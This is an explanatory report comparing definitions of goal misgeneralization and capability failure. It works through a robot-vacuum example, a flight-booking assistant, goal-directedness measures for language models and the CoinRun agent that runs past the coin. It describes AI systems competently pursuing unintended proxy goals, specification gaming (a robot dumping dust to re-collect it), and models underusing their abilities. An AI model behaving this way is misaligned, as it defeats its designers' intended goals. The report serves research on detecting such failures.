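# Goal misgeneralization or capability failure: how reported cases fit the definition

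## What the term requires of a failure

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained artificial intelligence (AI) system enters a new situation, keeps its skills, and uses them for a goal its designers did not intend. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, summarize it as a case where the capabilities carry over but the goal does not. In a capability failure, the system no longer acts competently in the new situation or lacks a skill that the task there needs. Researchers first demonstrated goal misgeneralization in agents that learn to play simple video games, and have since applied the label to image classifiers and language models. Published definitions differ, so some cases count under one but not another.

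Suppose the makers of a robot vacuum cleaner train it in a test flat over thousands of runs. In each run they give it a reward, a number that rises with the amount of crumbs it removes from the floor. A learning algorithm then adjusts the robot's policy, the rule that picks its next movement from its sensor readings, to make high rewards more likely. In the test flat, the crumbs nearly always lie under the kitchen table. A customer then takes the robot home to a flat where people eat on the sofa, so the crumbs lie beside it. This difference between the situations in training and those that come later is a distribution shift. Situations that differ in kind from the training ones are "out of distribution".

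If the robot catches its wheels in a customer's tasselled rug, which the test flat didn't have, and turns on the spot until its battery runs down, that is a capability failure. Alternatively, it might steer around the chairs, sweep the clean floor under the kitchen table in tidy lanes, and drive back to its dock past the crumbs by the sofa. The intended goal was to remove crumbs wherever they are, but the robot behaves as if its goal were to sweep under the table. This is a proxy goal, meaning a different goal that earned nearly the same reward in training but later leads to different behavior from the intended one.

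The word "nearly" matters because a few exceptions in training do not rule a proxy out. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove this for reinforcement learning, the training by reward just described, in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. If the reward is scaled so that every run scores between 0 and 1, and α is the share of training runs in which following the proxy can reduce the robot's reward, then a policy that follows the proxy perfectly loses at most α on average. Real training stops short of the best possible average, say within ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, training may produce the proxy policy. For example, if there are crumbs away from the table in 2 of every 100 runs, the table-sweeping robot still averages within 0.02 of the best score. The theorem shows that training can produce such a policy, but how often it does depends on which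 policies the learning algorithm favours.

### Origin of the distinction and of the name

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano distinguished the two kinds of failure in 2018. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, he called a failure benign when an agent does not behave capably in a novel situation, and malign when it behaves capably towards an unintended objective. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, put capabilities and alignment on separate axes, with alignment meaning the match between the objective a system pursues and the one its training rewarded. He noted that for some systems total confusion in a new situation may be preferable to competence, and acknowledged that neither axis had an obvious measure. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first explicit demonstrations in trained agents, calling the phenomenon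 "objective robustness failure". They cared about the distinction because an incompetent system causes accidents, while a competent one with the wrong objective can steer into arbitrarily bad states. In the revised paper of 2022 they switched to "goal misgeneralization", a term that Rohin Shah of the AI company DeepMind had proposed, because they wanted a single name that nobody would confuse with a badly specified reward.

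Goal misgeneralization is easily confused with specification gaming, in which a bad reward produces a capable system that does the wrong thing. If the makers had rewarded the vacuum cleaner for the dust passing through its nozzle, a robot that emptied its bin onto the floor and sucked the dust up again would earn a high reward while the floor stayed dirty. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the revised version of the 2021 paper, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) tell the two apart simply, by scoring the unwanted behaviour on the reward used in training. The bin-emptying robot scores high on this test, while the robot that sweeps a clean floor under the table scores close to zero.

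*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the same difference using three objectives, a scheme taken from earlier work at DeepMind. These are the ideal objective the designers have in mind, the design objective they write down, and the revealed objective shown by the system's behaviour. Specification gaming results from a gap between the ideal and design objectives, and goal misgeneralization from a gap between the design and revealed objectives. In goal misgeneralization, the training feedback was correct but compatible with more than one goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this observation into a proof. If two goals have the same best policies across the training situations, but the best policies for one do very badly by the standard of the other in some new situation, then a training method that does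 not favour some fully capable agents over others may produce one that optimizes the wrong goal there. Additional correct feedback of the same kind does not help.

However, Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the reward a designer specifies may itself be only a proxy, adequate in training but wrong later. The resulting behaviour can look much like goal misgeneralization, and only examining the reward function can distinguish the two.

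### The two definitions of 2022

Langosco and colleagues define the term for reinforcement learning only. Under their definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if, in the test environment, it earns low reward and its behaviour is better explained as that of an agent optimizing some reward than as that of a "device". A device is a mechanism that turns inputs into outputs without optimizing anything. They express "better explained" as a comparison of two probabilities. The definition does not depend on whether the policy could have carried out the intended task in the new environment.

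Shah and colleagues wanted a definition for any learning system, and they added a requirement. In their version, goal misgeneralization occurs when all of the following are true of a model in the test setting:

- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal;
- its capabilities include those it would need to achieve the intended goal.

Two words in this list have technical senses. Behaviour is *consistent* with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well in that setting without further tuning. A model is *capable* of a task in a setting if someone can tune it to perform the task well there quickly, compared with learning the task from scratch. The tuning might be a better prompt (the instructions and examples a language model receives) or fine-tuning (a short round of extra training on a small amount of data). Consistent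 goals are therefore the capabilities a model shows without any tuning. Behaviour can be consistent with several goals at once, and usually is during training.

Both groups use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", under which we can attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps predict what it will do. Neither group assumes that the system stores this goal internally.

The notion of capability comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), a study of Codex, a model that writes computer programs. The paper counts a model as capable of a task if it has the capacity for it, possibly in latent form. Ways to establish this include prompting, fine-tuning on far less data than the original training used, and direct surgery on the model, provided the technique draws out an existing ability rather than adding one. Shah and colleagues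 instead define a model as capable of a task if it can be quickly tuned to perform it. They call this definition provisional and hope for a better one.

An appendix to their paper gives an example small enough to check by hand. An assistant learns to book flights for a customer, Alice, by searching for three weights, on price, number of stops and night travel, that reproduce her past choices. Alice's own weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, stops most of all. In one of the two training examples, she chooses a non-stop night flight priced at 7 over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. Her weights give these flights scores of −10, −12 and −13. The weights 1, −5 and 2 give them scores of 9, 1 and 3, so the same flight ranks first, and these weights also reproduce her other choice. An assistant that learns them will favour expensive flights and night flights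 when the number of stops doesn't decide the choice, and in the test case it books the worst flight available.

Whether the assistant was capable of the intended goal depends on what counts as quick tuning, a question Shah and colleagues call "thorny". For the sake of the example, they allow anyone to edit the three weights directly. Setting the weights to Alice's values immediately produces the intended bookings, so the case is goal misgeneralization. The same assistant is not capable of minimizing the number of daytime flights, because it has no feature that registers them and changing the weights can't add one.

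### A case on which the definitions disagree

Suppose the same robot vacuum cleaner is in another flat, where all the crumbs lie on a tasselled rug by the window. The robot has never learned to drive on such a rug, and teaching it would take about as long as training a new robot from scratch. It never tries to drive on the rug. It goes to the kitchen table, sweeps the clean floor in lanes and returns to its dock, as it did in the flat with the sofa.

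The robot's reward is low and its behaviour is plainly purposeful, so the failure meets Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure, because no quick tuning would enable the robot to get the crumbs off the rug. The robot takes the same path in both flats, so a recording of its behaviour is enough to apply Langosco and colleagues' definition but not Shah and colleagues', which depends on what the robot would do after tuning.

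There is a case for including the extra requirement and a case for leaving it out. Shah and colleagues hold that it more precisely identifies the situations that concern them. It also matters in practice, because a robot that lacks the skill to clean the floor still won't be able to clean it after its goal is corrected. On the other hand, people usually worry about these failures because a system competently pursues the wrong objective. The robot in the flat with the rug and the robot in the flat with the sofa both do this, and any harm done on the way to the table is the same in either flat.

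The most recent formal definition, from Friedl and colleagues, again omits the requirement. Under it, an agent goal-misgeneralizes if it is optimal for the training objective in the training situations but, in new situations, is optimal for some other objective and falls far short on the training one. They measure the shortfall against the best policy the environment allows, whether or not the agent could soon learn that policy. The robot that ignores the rug would qualify, provided some policy could clean the rug. Optimality is an idealization suited to proofs, and a trained agent will at best come close to it.

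### Five conditions and the evidence for them

Shah and colleagues also set three requirements for the examples in their paper, which are looser than their definition. "Misgeneralization" requires that the designers trained the model to behave well in training and that it then behaves badly in deployment with no further tuning. "Robust capabilities" requires that the model has clear capabilities and visibly retains them. "Attributable goal" requires that the model scores near-optimally on some non-trivial task in the new setting. The retained capabilities do not have to be ones that the intended goal needs. The robot in the flat with the rug meets all three requirements but does not fit the definition.

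Together, the definitions and these requirements give five conditions: correct feedback, training success, retained skill, an attributable goal and available competence. This checklist is the report's own arrangement and appears in neither 2022 paper. The sources differ in how many of these conditions they require.

| Condition | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Friedl and colleagues |
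|---|---|---|---|
| Correct feedback | Background assumption | Explicit | Absent: the training objective is the standard, right or wrong |
| Training success | Background assumption | Explicit for examples | Explicit |
| Retained skill | Follows from goal-directed behaviour | Explicit for examples | Follows from optimality for another objective |
| Attributable goal | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |
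| Available competence | Absent | Explicit in the definition, absent from the requirements for examples | Absent |

An investigator can check for *correct feedback* in the records of how the system was trained. In a game, the reward code shows whether the system was rewarded for the intended event and nothing else. Human ratings are harder to check because raters can reward an answer that the designers would have rejected, so an investigator would need the raters' instructions and a sample of their judgements. A low score for the new behaviour on the original reward helps support the claim that the feedback was correct, because specification gaming would produce a high score.

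A failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the system first did well in training. To show this *training success*, the system should score close to the best attainable result in situations like those in training, preferably new ones. New situations matter because, as Koch and colleagues explain, learning algorithms trained without enough variety tend to memorize simple sequences of actions that fail when anything changes.

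*Retained skill* requires the system to act competently in the new situation, compared with a baseline such as a random policy or its own performance in training. It also helps to count runs separately by how they fail. If the vacuum cleaner jams in forty runs out of a hundred and sweeps under the table in the other sixty, only the sixty are candidates for goal misgeneralization, and an average score over all hundred would hide the difference.

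One can always find an *attributable goal* that fits a system's behaviour, because any behaviour is optimal for the goal of doing exactly that. This is why the task has to be non-trivial. Commenters on Mikulik's note *2-D Robustness* raised a related worry. Some robots choose their movements by a search that is too weak for the problem, and so fall short on the reward their designers gave them. An observer who assumes that such a robot plans perfectly will infer a reward it never had, and will mistake incompetence for a strange goal. To provide good evidence, a researcher should therefore name the proxy goal in advance, turn it into a score, and show that the system comes near the maximum. A correct prediction in altered conditions is stronger evidence still. For example, if someone moves the kitchen table into the bedroom, a robot whose proxy is "sweep under the table" should sweep in the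 bedroom, while one whose proxy is "sweep the north corner of the kitchen" should stay in the kitchen.

*Available competence* needs a separate experiment. The direct test is to train a copy of the system briefly in the new situation, with reward for the intended goal, and compare how much training it needs with how much an untrained system needs. A vacuum cleaner that learns to clean beside the sofa in ten runs, when a new one takes ten thousand, already had the competence. Chen and colleagues also allow an indirect test, in which a model counts as having a skill if it can do another task that requires it. A robot that picks up crumbs whenever they lie on its way to the table can evidently lift them, but it may not be able to find them across a room.

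Results in between are hard to interpret. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes this problem for language models, where fine-tuning sometimes elicits an existing ability and sometimes teaches a new one. In both cases, the model can start from the same score and become more accurate as the data grows, so accuracy, loss curves and the number of examples needed do not cleanly separate the two. If the vacuum cleaner learned to cross the rug in half as many runs as a new robot needs, the quick-tuning test would be inconclusive, because Shah and colleagues set no threshold for how quick the tuning must be.

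## The criterion calculated on scripted paths

Under the definition of Langosco and colleagues, a policy's low reward counts as goal misgeneralization only if the policy still behaves more like an agent with a goal than like a device. They check this with a calculation from Orseau, McGill and Legg's *Agents and Devices* (2018), which compares how well the agent and device descriptions predict what the system does. Newton's laws predict the curve a falling stone follows, while "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For a program that plays Go well, "it tries to win" is far simpler than a list of its weights.

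### Two explanations of one path

The calculation starts from a path, written τ, which is the sequence of positions a system passes through and the moves it makes. The path gets two probabilities:

P(τ | agent) = Σ P(R) · P(τ | R), summed over all goals R

P(τ | device) = Σ P(d) · P(τ | d), summed over all devices d

Here R is a reward function representing one possible goal. P(R) is the goal's prior, the probability an observer gives it before seeing the path, and P(τ | R) is the probability of the path if the system pursues that goal. In the second line, d is a fixed rule that turns what the system sees into moves, P(d) is the rule's prior, and P(τ | d) is the probability of the path if the system follows the rule. Orseau and colleagues call each sum a mixture because it combines the predictions of many goals or many rules.

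In the grid that Langosco and colleagues use, each goal is a single square, with a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The prior is uniform over goals and uniform over devices. An agent's move can depend on its row and column, whereas a device responds only to the kind of cell in front of it (empty, wall, start or goal). A device can therefore follow a rule like "turn right at a wall" but cannot reach a particular square from every position in the grid.

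The method allows for agents that make mistakes. It assumes that an agent takes a best move towards its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and it averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. Suppose there are four possible moves and exactly one is best at each step. If k of the T moves in a path are best moves, the average comes to

P(τ | R) = 1 / [3^(T−k) · (T+1) · C(T, k)]

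where C(T, k) is the number of ways to pick k steps out of T. A path of 20 best moves has a probability of 1 in 21. With 15 best moves out of 20, the figure drops to about 1 in 79 million. With 5, which is what chance would produce, it is about 1 in 4.7 trillion, which is worse than the 1 in 1.1 trillion for picking every move at random. If the grid has 400 possible goals, the prior divides each of these figures by 400. The perfect route can easily afford that, at 1 in 8,400.

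Orseau and colleagues give the two descriptions equal odds in advance. Because the probabilities are so small, they report negative natural logarithms, which one can read as costs: the lower the cost, the better the description predicts the path. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent:

P(agent | τ) = 1 / (1 + e^(agent cost − device cost))

### Four kinds of path in a 20 by 20 grid

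To try out the definition, Langosco and colleagues wrote scripts that produce four kinds of path. In the table, g is the fixed square where the goal always lay in the imagined training.

| Kind of path | Script | Agent cost | Device cost | Reported probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | Shortest route from a random start to g, where the goal is | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
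| Goal misgeneralization | Shortest route from a random start to g, although the goal is at a random square | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Random moves for 50 steps from a random start; on meeting the route memorized in training, follow it to g | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | Shortest route from a random start to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For goal misgeneralization, the agent cost is 15.9 lower than the device cost, which means that a path is about eight million times more probable under the agent description. The robust paths also fit the agent description better, as expected. They differ from the misgeneralizing paths in reward, because only the robust policy reaches the actual goal. The in-distribution and misgeneralizing paths follow the same rule but have different costs, and Langosco and colleagues do not explain why.

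For capability failure, the agent cost is 72 and the device cost is 69. The formula gives a probability of 0.047 for this difference of 3, but the reported probability is 0.0674, which corresponds to a difference of 2.63. Rounding alone could explain the gap. If 72 and 69 are rounded to whole numbers, the true difference could be anywhere from 2 to 4, and the probability anywhere from 0.12 to 0.02. Averaging over many paths also matters, because the average of the probabilities is not the probability calculated from the average costs. For example, two paths with differences of 1 and 5 have an average difference of 3, but their probabilities are 0.269 and 0.007, which average 0.138. The formula works exactly for a single path. Orseau and colleagues scored one random path of 100 steps at 141.64 as a device and 144.11 as an agent, and the difference of 2.47 gives their reported probability of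 0.08.

The device description's log loss of 69 is about what random choice would give, since fifty moves picked evenly from four directions have a log loss of 50 × ln 4, or 69.3. The agent description does slightly worse, so the calculation classes the policy as a device without having found any mechanism behind its behaviour. By contrast, when Orseau and colleagues made the system run in circles for 25 steps, the device description's log loss was only 18.01, compared with 34.7 for random choice and 37.48 for the agent description, because a simple reflex predicts the circles well.

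### How far the test reaches

The test shows that the formula gives the expected answers on clear cases. Langosco and colleagues did not use the formula to score any trained network, including their own maze agents, whose behaviour the misgeneralizing script imitates. The failing policy is scripted to move at random, on the assumption that a network which had memorized one route would be lost everywhere else. A real network might fail in a more orderly way, or head for a goal with many detours.

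Some of the paths in *Agents and Devices* suggest how the criterion would classify such cases. In one, the system takes 66 steps to reach a blue balloon that it could have reached in 36. The agent description still fits better, scoring 72.04 against 83.53 for the device description, where lower is better. In another, the system sets off for one balloon and turns towards a different one before it arrives. If the agent mixture assumes a single goal throughout, it scores 92.14 against 64.49 for the device description, and the system counts as a device. Allowing occasional changes of goal lowers the agent score to 30.30, and the system then counts as an agent. Langosco and colleagues left out this allowance, so their version could mistake a capable agent that switches between two proxy goals for a capability failure.

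They acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define. In the grid, one can list every square as a possible goal, but in a video game the possible goals include touching a wall, collecting an object and moving right, and nobody has a complete list. They also note that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments because it requires finding the best moves for every candidate goal. Systems with several agents also don't fit the framework well.

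### Flight booking, where quick tuning is exact

The scripted paths don't come from a trained system, so the grid cannot show whether a failing system could quickly learn the intended task. Shah and colleagues added this condition, and their flight-booking assistant is simple enough to test against it. The assistant's learned weights on price, stops and night travel are 1, −5 and 2, while Alice's are −1, −5 and −3.

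Alice's two past choices were both non-stop night flights, picked over one-stop alternatives. If p, s and n are the weights on price, stops and night flights, her choices only require that s ≤ 3p, s ≤ n − p and s ≤ n + p. Both sets of weights meet these conditions. When s is −5, the training data do not determine whether she likes or dislikes high prices and night flights.

Quick tuning here means resetting the three weights, so the assistant is capable of exactly those tasks that some choice of weights expresses. These include Alice's own bookings and, with weights of 1, 0 and 0, always booking the most expensive flight. Researchers don't have to decide how much retraining is too much, as they would for a neural network, because there they generally cannot identify the weights that hold the goal and change them directly.

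### Goal and competence in the same behaviour

A more basic objection is that different combinations of a goal and competence at pursuing it can explain the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, while studying how a machine might learn human preferences. In their model, a planner p turns a reward function R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces π.

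The vacuum cleaner sweeps the clean floor under the kitchen table while crumbs lie by the sofa. It may be a good planner with the goal of sweeping under the table. It could equally be a bad planner with the goal of removing crumbs, or a planner that wants to keep away from the table but always does the worst it can by that goal. The case is goal misgeneralization on the first reading and a capability failure on the second. Watching the robot in more flats would not show which reading is right, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the robot would do in every situation.

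A preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. By that measure, some absurd pairs are close to the simplest possible, including the one whose planner ignores its reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the program's length. They also claim that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer than the absurd ones, but their arguments for this are qualitative. They conclude that the observer must add assumptions about goals or planning that cannot come from observation.

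The calculation on the grid makes such an assumption, namely that agents err only at random. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is trying to reach the crumbs, but its map of the flat is mirrored, so it drives straight to the wrong corner. The calculation would classify it as a capable agent whose goal is that corner, even though the fault is in its map.

Defenders of the distinction can reply that researchers have evidence beyond behaviour, because they can fine-tune a system or change its prompt and see whether the missing skill appears. Fine-tuning does add information, since a policy alone doesn't show how quickly the system would learn a different one. But quick learning is evidence of available competence and doesn't identify the goal. The robot with the mirrored map might learn to reach the crumbs in a few runs, just like a robot that had the wrong goal. Prompting adds less, because a language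 model's prompt is part of its input, so its answers to other prompts belong to the same policy. Researchers still have to assume that the new prompt changed the goal and left the abilities alone.

A commenter on *2-D Robustness* suggested measuring a system's competence in a new situation by inferring a reward function from its behaviour there, training a new system to do equally well on that reward, and counting the training steps. A large count would indicate real skill. However, the count depends on the inferred reward, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof calls that inference into question.

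### Later measures and trained networks

Researchers proposed several other measures of goal-directedness between 2024 and 2026. They have applied three of the four described here to trained networks, but none of those networks had learned a task with correct feedback and then failed under a distribution shift.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines the measure closest to the grid calculation, maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much assuming a given goal improves predictions of a system's moves over random guessing. The predictions come from a model of the agent whose level of rationality is set to whatever value predicts best. A mouse that can turn left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, while a mouse that always goes towards it scores 0.69. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, which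 is an example of the reversed pair from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure only on policies for a 4-by-10 grid and left distribution shifts to future work. They also warn that any deterministic policy looks fully goal-directed if the candidate goals can refer to its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask how much more likely a policy is to come from optimizing a randomly chosen reward than from choosing a policy at random. For a language model, they had to use a substitute for this measure. They fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, scoring some copies on every token (word or piece of a word) and others on one or ten random tokens per text. A classifier using the models' internal activations could tell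 the copies apart, even on a second set of problems. This shows that the style of training affects a model's activations, but it is weak evidence about whether the model pursues a goal.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, come closer to separating a missing skill from an unused one. Their score is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of skills − random result)

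A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, even if it does the task badly. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block repeatedly, but the measurements had random errors. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately each model estimated a block's height when that was its only task, then simulated the towers it would build with that accuracy. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task, and most built worse towers than their abilities allowed. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

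This is direct evidence of available competence in trained models, although the score covers only the goal stated in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short, which would conflict with measuring carefully. A low score could therefore reflect either another goal or a lack of persistence, and the formula does not distinguish between the two.

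Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used grids again, with a trained network, the language model GPT-OSS-20B. On a grid that contained a useless key, the model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When the key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model collected it 67.3% of the time. The key looks like a weak proxy goal, though the model seldom gave up the real goal for it on the first grid.

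Arghal and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the model's internal activations. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves broadly fitted that map. Such evidence could help with the mirrored-map problem, since a move that is wrong on the real grid may be right on the model's internal map. The experimenters kept the whole grid visible because, when part of it was hidden, even leading models wandered back and forth, and it was hard to tell whether they lacked the ability or were not pursuing the goal.

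## The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin

The best-known case of goal misgeneralization in a trained network comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a single coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. The agent had learned its task from correct feedback and then failed under a distribution shift, so all five conditions apply to it. Two other groups have repeated the experiment, and others have studied the internals of similar networks, but they disagree on some details.

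### The game and two ways to fail at it

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. A program generates each level from a number, so the supply of new levels is practically endless. The character starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles between them. A level ends when the character collects the coin, when it touches an obstacle and dies, or after 1,000 time steps. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin.

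Langosco and colleagues used a slightly later version of the game, in which the coin gives a reward of 10. They trained each agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. At each step, the network chose a move based on a single image of the screen, with no memory of earlier images.

The large number of training levels matters because the agent learns from them to deal with saws, monsters and chasms wherever they turn up. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained similar agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two agents for each number. The agents trained on 100 levels completed only 62% and 64% of new ones, and appeared to have memorized how many steps remained until the end. Both agents trained on 100,000 levels completed about 99% of new ones.

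In the test, Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random spot that the character could reach and changed nothing else in the game. The agent still navigated the level competently, but it generally ignored the coin. Since a level doesn't end until the character collects the coin, dies or runs out of time, an agent that has missed the coin can spend a long time at the end of the level. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) shows one jumping up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin lies in plain view behind it.

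For comparison, Langosco and colleagues presented a capability failure in the same game in their conference slides, where they changed the contrast of the agent's input images. This corrupts the agent's view of everything it needs in order to move, including platforms and monsters, whereas moving the coin leaves those objects unchanged. The slides give no success rate for the contrast test, so it only illustrates the difference between the two kinds of failure.

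### How the runs were sorted

Langosco and colleagues sorted runs by how they ended. They counted a run as a capability failure if the character died or got stuck without reaching either the coin or the end of the level, and as goal misgeneralization if it missed the coin and reached the end. However, they measured the capability failure rate on the training levels, where the coin was typically at the end, and the goal misgeneralization rate on the altered levels. Because the two rates come from different runs, adding or comparing them can't show which failure was more common after the coin moved.

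The obstacles stay the same when the coin moves, so the death rate on training levels is probably a fair guide to the death rate on altered ones, but this is still a guess. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later avoided having to guess with maze agents by checking performance on the proxy goal in the altered levels.

Sorting failures by outcome can also hide their cause. In one level that Armstrong and colleagues describe, the coin lies on a ledge with monsters behind it, and the agent stays stuck on the left. Under Langosco and colleagues' rule, this is a capability failure because the agent reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. Armstrong and colleagues attribute it to the agent's goal. Going right requires getting past the monsters, but an agent that seeks the coin can take it and end the level before they arrive. Their own agent, adapted to seek the coin, did this.

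Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the training levels. Randomizing 2% of the levels was enough to make goal misgeneralization much rarer, and higher shares reduced it further. A commenter on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), the post where these results first appeared online, described the reduction at 2% as threefold.

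So few levels with random coins plausibly make such a difference because training is precise enough to pick up the small loss from ignoring the coin. An agent that only runs right will touch many coins by accident, and Armstrong and colleagues' agent missed about 41% of them. With random coins in 2% of levels, such an agent would lose about 0.8% of the available reward over the whole of training. The agents that Hilton and colleagues trained on 100,000 levels failed on only about 0.5% of their training levels, which is less than that loss.

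The same commenter noticed that capability failures became more frequent as the share of random coins grew. He suggested that some of these agents had learned they needed to do more than run right but were not yet good enough to do it. If so, some of the improvement in the agent's goal came with a loss of competence. The post includes no test of this explanation.

### Coins collected by accident

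A running character hits some coins by chance, so a researcher needs to know how many it would collect if it ignored them. Three groups estimated this in different ways.

| Study | What the agent was compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | The estimated rate at which an agent would run into an invisible coin | Goal misgeneralization was less frequent than this estimate implies for an agent that ignores coins |
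| Shah and colleagues | The same agent on levels with the coin made invisible | Nearly identical reward |
| Armstrong and colleagues | A script that moves right, jumps right or moves down and right at random | The agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and the script in 55.50% |

Shah and colleagues made the cleanest comparison because they changed only whether the agent could see the coin. They trained agents from 10 random starting points and tested each on 1,000 runs. They also used a different learning algorithm, about 100 million training levels, and a network with memory, so the failure does not depend on Langosco and colleagues' particular set-up. The memory also matters because it could in principle let an agent turn back for a coin that had left the screen.

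Armstrong and colleagues tested their trained agent on 50,000 altered levels, enough that chance would shift a success rate by only about 0.2 percentage points. The gap of 3.63 points is therefore probably not due to chance. They think the trained agent simply survives longer because it has learned to avoid monsters and lava, which is plausible, since a character that dies early passes fewer coins. But the script lacks both the agent's interest in coins, if it has any, and its skill at staying alive, so the comparison can't separate their effects. For this reason they also watched the agent, and saw it carry on past the coin.

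Langosco and colleagues' result is the most compatible with the agent responding to the coin in some way. Even the agent that had only seen coins at the end showed goal misgeneralization less often than their estimate for an agent that treats the coin as invisible. The coin may have attracted it slightly. But a run that ends in death does not count as goal misgeneralization either, so more deaths on the altered levels could lower the rate without the agent collecting any more coins. Counting all three outcomes (coin, end without coin, neither) on the same levels would distinguish between these explanations.

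All three groups conclude that the agent collects most of its coins by accident, but they disagree about whether the coin has a small effect or practically none. Their scores are not directly comparable. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the original paper's, and that one of that paper's authors confirmed the use of a different baseline.

The 59% figure also puts the agent's "low reward" into perspective. The reward is low compared with the roughly 99% that agents achieve on ordinary levels, but a script that can't see anything gets almost as much as this agent, because a randomly placed coin is often on the way to the right. The score alone is therefore poor evidence about the agent's goal, so researchers had to test the goal in other ways.

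### Running right or running to the wall

In the training levels, moving right, reaching the end wall and collecting the coin all led to the same reward. To separate moving right from reaching the wall, Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the character could pass through the end wall. An agent whose goal was the wall should stop there or come back to it. The agent reached the wall in 114 runs, and each time it went through and kept moving right. This makes it unlikely that the agent would stop at the wall more than about 2.6% of the time.

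The wording used to describe the agent's behavior also matters. "Reach the end of the level" is a natural description of what the agent does on ordinary levels, but "move right" is the one that matched its behavior in the test.

The evidence from the network itself is less clear. Langosco and colleagues used an actor-critic method, in which one network has two outputs, an actor and a critic. The actor alone chooses the moves. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses its estimates to adjust the actor. The researchers compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

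They also made maps of which parts of the image most affected the critic's estimate. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. This evidence is weaker, since the maps did occasionally highlight the coin, and it was often hard to tell whether an object raised or lowered the estimate. Langosco and colleagues accept that the coin might still affect the critic's estimate somewhat.

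In a typical run with the passable wall, the critic's estimate peaked when the character stood just left of the wall. The actor then moved the character through the wall, to places the critic rated lower. The critic had therefore learned to associate reward with the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", because the actor learned from a critic that had itself learned the wrong cue.

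Neither 2022 definition requires a goal inside the network, so only the actor's behaviour counts. Still, the mismatch is a reason to doubt that the network stores a single wrong goal which researchers could find and replace. It also makes a wrong goal harder to distinguish from a mistake. The critic forecasts reward, and a high forecast next to a wall with no coin is wrong. Langosco and colleagues roughly equate capabilities with understanding how the environment works, and goals with understanding the reward. By that division, a wrong forecast about where reward comes from belongs with the goal. Someone who sees it as an ordinary prediction error could reasonably put it with the capabilities.

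In 2021, jbkjr and Langosco described "move right" as a proxy in the space of actions, since it specifies a direction and doesn't refer to any object on the screen. A script that only ever moves right would also satisfy it, which raises the question of whether it is a goal or only a habit. Unlike the script, the trained agent adjusts its moves to what lies ahead. Hilton and colleagues demonstrated this by editing a standard CoinRun agent's network so that the agent was partly blind to saws. Saws then killed it in 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, while its other abilities showed no measurable change. Getting to the right-hand end alive takes skill, so it is reasonable to treat it as a non-trivial task.

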